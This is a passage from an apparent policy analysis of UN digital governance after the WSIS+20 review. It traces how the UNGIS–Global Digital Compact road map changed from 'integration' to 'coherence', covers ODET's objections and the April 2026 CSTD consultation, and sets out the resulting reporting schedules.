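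Under paragraph 121, UNGIS continues, and its remit extends beyond the WSIS texts to digital matters in general. The paragraph also specifies who staffs it. Governments have separately required the action line facilitators to draw up their road maps in coordination with UNGIS. Paragraph 121 does not change ODET's tasks, because those come from the Compact. Nor does it mention the WGDT, which the Secretary-General had set up a year earlier. If governments had wanted to close that group, they would surely have said so, although "the" mechanism could be read to mean the only one.

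ITU has since described the outcome in stronger terms than the text supports. In March 2026 it reported that governments had confirmed it as "permanent" secretariat, but paragraph 121 does not use that word. By July, ITU was reporting that members at the UNGIS meeting had recognised their group as the UN's "principal coordination mechanism for digital cooperation". That may well be the members' view, but governments have not described the group that way.

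Budget cuts could affect ODET more than either paragraph could, because ODET is part of the Secretariat. In April 2025, Gill expressed hope that the WSIS review would "dovetail" with the UN80 efficiency programme but proposed nothing for ODET itself.

### ITU's own instructions: Resolution 140

ITU also needs authority from its own members, which comes mainly from Resolution 140 on ITU's role in implementing WSIS. The Plenipotentiary Conference, ITU's highest body, last revised the resolution in Bucharest in 2022. Two ITU Council resolutions add detail.

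The ITU secretariat's *Gap analysis on updating Council Resolutions 1332 and 1334* (2026) compared all three with the WSIS+20 outcome. According to the Russian Federation's *Proposed Revision of Council Resolution 1332* (2026), the analysis found that governments had created no new mandates at WSIS+20, and that the gaps were in precision and clarity and did not require a larger role for ITU. Russia still wanted the Council to act quickly, because the CSTD expects reports on finance and the action lines in spring 2027. It left further changes until after the next Plenipotentiary Conference, where it expected governments to revise Resolution 140.

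That conference ended in Doha on 27 November 2026. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that 179 of ITU's 194 member states attended and 158 signed the Final Acts, the collected decisions. ITU posted a provisional version the same day but restricted it to authorised users, so outsiders could not yet compare any new Resolution 140 with paragraph 121. The resolution can instruct only ITU, so it cannot bring ODET into UNGIS or merge the two groups.

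## Integration or coherence: the joint road map and reporting

UNGIS and the WGDT stayed separate, so the main attempt to join the two agreements was the joint road map. Governments described it differently in two 2025 resolutions. In July, ECOSOC recommended that UNGIS write a road map "to integrate the Global Digital Compact commitments into the World Summit architecture" (resolution 2025/18, paragraph 133). In December, the General Assembly asked for one that would "strengthen coherence" between the two agreements (resolution 80/173, paragraph 122). UNGIS's *Draft Joint Implementation Road Map for WSIS–GDC Coherence* (2026) quotes both passages on its first page but does not comment on the difference.

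The choice between integration and coherence hardly matters for the connectivity indicators, because the same statisticians would do the work either way, but it matters more for AI. Integration would bring the Compact's AI commitments under WSIS bodies, so the CSTD would probably review progress on them and report to ECOSOC. Under coherence, the AI panel and the Global Dialogue would answer to the bodies governments chose when setting them up, and WSIS agencies would only need to follow their work and avoid duplicating it.

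### How the wording changed

The UN General Assembly's *Zero Draft*, written by the two ambassadors leading the WSIS+20 talks, repeated ECOSOC's phrase word for word. It also went further than the road map by proposing that a yearly report cover both agreements and that ECOSOC and the CSTD follow the Compact's implementation as well as that of WSIS.

By 7 November the road map's purpose had become coherence, but the UN General Assembly drafts of 7 November and 3 December still called for the "integration" of the WSIS arrangements with the Compact. The draft of 11 December replaced "integration", "alignment" and "convergence" with "coherence" in the paragraphs on how the two agreements fit together.

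| | Zero Draft | 7 November | 3 December | 11 December and final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preamble | Reaffirms the Compact | Reaffirms the Compact | Reaffirms the Compact | Welcomes the summit that adopted it |
| Purpose of the road map | Integration | Coherence | Coherence | Coherence |
| WSIS arrangements and the Compact | Integration | Integration | Integration | Coherence |
| Secretary-General's WSIS report | Yearly, on both agreements | Yearly, with updates on the Compact | Every two years, with updates on the Compact | Every two years, no mention of the Compact |
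| What the CSTD assesses | Progress on WSIS and on the Compact | Progress on WSIS, and how well the two align | Progress on WSIS, and how well the two align | Progress on WSIS |

The last two rows probably matter more than the choice between "integration" and "coherence". A government can interpret "coherence" broadly, but it cannot easily use the paragraph to argue for a joint report when the text no longer mentions one.

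The same draft also changed the preamble. In earlier drafts, governments reaffirmed the Pact for the Future and the Compact. In the final text, they welcome "the convening" of the summit at which the Assembly adopted the Pact and its annexes, which does not renew a commitment to the documents themselves. The final text still uses "reaffirming" for the 2030 Agenda, one paragraph earlier. Governments also deleted a remark that the Compact had reinforced the values of multi-stakeholder cooperation.

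The drafts do not record who asked for these changes or why. The changes did not formally weaken the Compact, since resolution 79/1 still stands. In paragraph 25 of the final text, governments still call closing digital divides fundamental to achieving the Compact's objective and commitments.

Supporters of integration kept some of what they wanted. In paragraph 122, the UN General Assembly asked for a "unified" approach to digital cooperation and a road map "consistent with the recommendations" of ECOSOC, which had recommended integration. The aim of integration also survived in Geneva, where CSTD's *Report on the twenty-ninth session* (2026), dated 8 May, still described the road map as a plan "to integrate" the Compact's commitments into the WSIS architecture, although the Assembly had used a different verb five months earlier.

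### ODET's objection, and its own proposals

In its comments on the Zero Draft, the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) called the request for a road map "redundant" because the UNGIS matrix and the Implementation Map already existed. It feared a third "mapping" would add confusion. It also argued that integration could challenge "the integrity of the Pact", because bodies outside WSIS were responsible for several of the Compact's tasks.

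ODET offered two alternatives. UNGIS agencies could add their own detailed milestones, up to 2027, to the annex of the existing Map. If governments wanted to keep the paragraph, they could instead note the matrix and the Map with appreciation and ask for nothing new.

The charge of redundancy is fair if the road map is one more table of matches, but weaker if it settles who does what next, because neither existing document was designed to decide which agency should give way when two do similar work. Switzerland and the European Union came closest to making this case in April 2026, although they were commenting on UNGIS's draft and not replying to ODET. The EU treated the matrix and the draft as a foundation and said the next step was "to move from mapping to implementation". In effect, it accepted ODET's point that the mapping was done, but not that the work could stop there.

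Both sides wanted more detailed milestones but disagreed about where to put them. ODET preferred the Map, which came from a group it co-chairs, and most governments preferred a road map from UNGIS, for which ITU is the secretariat.

ODET had been more open to shared mechanisms a few months earlier. In a June 2025 statement to the two ambassadors, it said that integration proposals made at the CSTD that spring could work in three areas. The UN could report on both agreements through the WSIS progress report. It could consult people outside government through the WSIS Forum, the IGF and the IGF's national and regional meetings. It could monitor progress through either the WSIS stocktaking database or a new UN website on digital cooperation. ODET also suggested updating the action lines to reflect twenty years of change.

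Even then, ODET set limits. Governments were still negotiating the AI panel and Dialogue and would decide whom those two bodies would answer to, and the Human Rights Council might oversee some of the Compact's human rights objectives. So ODET took a fairly consistent position that it would share reports and meetings with WSIS but not supervision.

The yearly joint report proposed in the Zero Draft was close to what ODET, the Compact's own office, had suggested in June. ODET did not ask governments to delete it, but they took the Compact out of the report. The final resolution therefore keeps the two agreements further apart on reporting than ODET had proposed.

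### What UNGIS drafted

UNGIS presented its draft to the CSTD in April 2026. It is seven pages long, including an annex that lists existing bodies and projects.

The matches are simpler than those in the matrix. UNGIS grouped the Compact's content under seven themes and matched each with two to five action lines. Universal connectivity is matched with C2 (infrastructure), C3 (access to information) and C6 (laws and regulation). AI governance, together with human rights and ethics, is matched with five lines. Data governance is matched with C3, C6 and C10 (ethics). That is more believable than the "all" in the Implementation Map's row for the data governance working group, though the theme is wider than that group. The only explanation UNGIS gave, in half a sentence, is that work on data governance supports C6, the action line on enabling environments.

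The division of labour mostly describes what each body already does:

- UNGIS keeps the matrix up to date and convenes the agencies.
- The action line facilitators write a road map for each line, as governments had asked in paragraph 113 of the WSIS+20 resolution.
- The WGDT reports on the Compact's milestones and coordinates with the action lines.
- The UN's regional commissions carry out the work in their regions and send their findings back.
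- The WSIS Forum and the IGF provide places to discuss it.

The draft does not resolve one possible duplication. ITU runs the WSIS stocktaking database, which now also records projects that fit the Compact, and ODET runs the Digital Cooperation Portal, which tracks the Compact's implementation. In June 2025 ODET had suggested monitoring through one or the other. UNGIS kept both and did not explain how to avoid collecting the same projects twice. A company or charity with a project on rural internet access might not know where to enter it.

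The timeline runs from the matrix of December 2024 to the Compact's review in 2027. Nearly every entry is a meeting or a document due at one. This helps diplomats plan, but it does not commit any agency to a result by a given date.

### Is WSIS the "primary global framework"?

According to UNGIS, governments confirmed in December 2025 that WSIS is still "the primary global framework guiding digital cooperation". The closest support for this in the resolution is paragraph 18, which governments added that month. In it, they reaffirm the centrality of the action lines as "the main framework for translating the World Summit vision into concrete outcomes".

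Paragraph 18 is narrower than the UNGIS wording. It concerns the action lines, whereas UNGIS wrote about WSIS as a whole, and it calls them the main framework for carrying out the WSIS vision, which is a smaller subject than digital cooperation. A government could accept this and still think that the Compact is the primary framework for governing AI, or that there isn't one. Governments did use "primary" in paragraph 96, but they applied it to the IGF and only for discussion of internet governance.

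UNGIS also wrote that the Assembly's resolution reinforces the CSTD's role in following up and reviewing the Compact, which is partly right. Paragraph 123 describes the Commission's job as assessing WSIS outcomes, and paragraph 125 lists it among several contributors to the Compact's review. Governments had considered giving it a larger role but dropped the idea.

UNGIS could have defended the more modest claim that WSIS is the broadest UN framework for digital matters. Souter wrote for APC that none of the newer agreements offers the kind of holistic framework WSIS had attempted. The claim may well be true, but it would not give WSIS authority over other UN frameworks.

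### The consultation of 21 April 2026

The CSTD took comments on the draft during its April session. Its *Consultation on the Joint Implementation Road Map by UNGIS* (2026) includes machine-generated transcripts of several statements, so the exact wording is less certain than the substance. All the speakers in these transcripts thanked or congratulated UNGIS, and most asked for changes.

The most common complaint was that the draft was too vague to act on. Switzerland called it a first version and wanted a "2.0" with more detailed timelines, clearer responsibilities and measurable outcomes. The United Kingdom asked for similar changes and for an analysis of opportunities and challenges. Austria said the draft needed to be "operationalized".

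Italy, speaking for the EU, focused on the road maps for individual action lines, which are due in 2027. The EU wanted each line's facilitators to name the most relevant Compact commitments and development targets, point out gaps and overlaps, and set priorities, with indicators and milestones where appropriate. This is probably the most practical of the suggestions, because a facilitator such as ITU controls its own programmes, and UNGIS has no control over them. But the EU also wanted this done within existing mandates and resources, which limits how much new work any facilitator can promise.

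Switzerland and Austria added that UNGIS and the WGDT should work together more closely. Neither proposed merging them.

Portugal objected that the draft went beyond the agreed language in a few places and gave parts of the WSIS structure a more central role than governments had given them. It did not name a passage, though the "primary global framework" sentence fits. Portugal wanted the road map to remain a practical tool and to keep coordination among agencies separate from oversight. Italy's statement for the EU also covered Portugal, and in it the EU welcomed efforts to keep the Compact "firmly anchored" in the WSIS architecture. The two positions are compatible but differ in emphasis, which suggests that European governments agreed more on avoiding new bodies than on how far WSIS should lead.

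Other speakers listed omissions from the draft. ODET, which now called it an "excellent basis for further work", named the UN's annual forum on science, technology and innovation, stronger links with human rights bodies in Geneva, and the 2027 AI Dialogue in New York. UNGIS had included only the July 2026 Dialogue in Geneva. ODET also suggested looking beyond the WSIS architecture to those developed since, an argument it had made in 2025 in less friendly terms.

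The Association for Progressive Communications wanted the draft to give UN Women a specific role and include more on human rights bodies, including the regional commissions for Africa and the Americas. It also said the draft overlooked the IGF's national and regional meetings. This criticism is slightly unfair because UNGIS did mention the meetings, although it gave them no task in the division of labour.

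These requests are in tension with the demand for detail. ODET admitted that it was hard to know when to stop listing UN bodies, and a longer list would not have given Switzerland the timelines it wanted.

Three days later the CSTD adopted a draft resolution on WSIS for ECOSOC. Guatemala, Paraguay and Ecuador dissociated themselves from a paragraph on the gender digital divide, and Paraguay recorded its position on references to the 2030 Agenda. The United States made a general statement, but the CSTD report does not summarise it, so the report does not show whether the United States objected to the Compact or accepted it.

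### What ECOSOC asked for next

ECOSOC adopted the text on 21 July 2026 as resolution 2026/13. In ECOSOC's *Assessment of the progress made in the implementation* (2026), governments took note of the "first version" of the road map and called on UNGIS to report to the CSTD every year on updated versions, with detailed timelines, clear responsibilities and measurable targets.

Much of that wording came from the April consultation. The list of timelines, responsibilities and targets, set within a "forward-looking and operational implementation framework", closely follows the Swiss statement, and the request to analyse opportunities and challenges follows the British one. Switzerland had an advantage because the Swiss vice-chair of the CSTD moderated the consultation and, with the Brazilian vice-chair, led the informal talks on the resolution.

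The result also suits Portugal, whose concern may have influenced it. ECOSOC repeated the narrower language of paragraph 18 and did not adopt "primary global framework". Elsewhere governments leaned towards WSIS. They described the WSIS vision as the foundation for aligning the WSIS system with the Compact's implementation (paragraph 3) and reaffirmed a role for the CSTD in the Compact's "follow-up and review process" (paragraph 60). The Assembly had removed stronger language of this kind seven months earlier, and ECOSOC cannot override the Assembly, so paragraph 60 is best read as referring to the contribution the CSTD was already due to make in 2027.

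### Shared reports, separate reviews

The joint road map is the only regular report devoted to both agreements. The road maps for individual action lines will also connect them.

| Report or review | Subject | Goes to | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updated joint road map | Both | CSTD | Every year |
| Action line road maps | WSIS, with links to the Compact | CSTD | April 2027 |
| Secretary-General's WSIS report | WSIS | CSTD, then ECOSOC | Every two years |
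| Review based on the Secretary-General's progress report | The Compact | General Assembly | Session opening in September 2027 |
| 20-year review's successor | WSIS | General Assembly | 2035 |

At its session of 19–23 April 2027, the CSTD expects to receive the road maps, a review of digital indicators, recommendations on finance, an account of UNGIS's own reforms, and the IGF's annual report. Facilitators must also give a joint briefing before the session, as they will every year. The effort to avoid duplication has thus produced several new reports, although they go to one meeting.

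The CSTD will probably have no Secretary-General's report on WSIS in 2027. The provisional agenda lists none under the WSIS item, which suggests that the next one is due in 2028, after the Compact's review has begun. Under the Zero Draft, the CSTD would have received a report on both agreements in April 2027. Without one, the updated road map will have to be the main explanation of how the two agreements fit together, and its value will depend on whether UNGIS adds the detail that governments asked for.

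It is also unclear how much attention the General Assembly will pay to the road map. In paragraph 125, governments only encouraged the Compact's review meeting to consider coherence with WSIS. Schoemaker distinguished a wide review, which would assess the Compact alongside other digital arrangements, from a narrow one, which would assess only the Compact's own paragraphs. A narrow review could leave out the road map almost entirely.

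The Assembly will have another chance to consider the road map in 2030, when it reviews the 2030 Agenda. In paragraph 126, governments agreed to submit the WSIS+20 resolution to that review and called on the Assembly to "take into account" the road map's outcomes. Earlier drafts had asked the Assembly to review those outcomes. Paragraph 127, which covers the 2035 WSIS review, mentions only the outcomes of WSIS.
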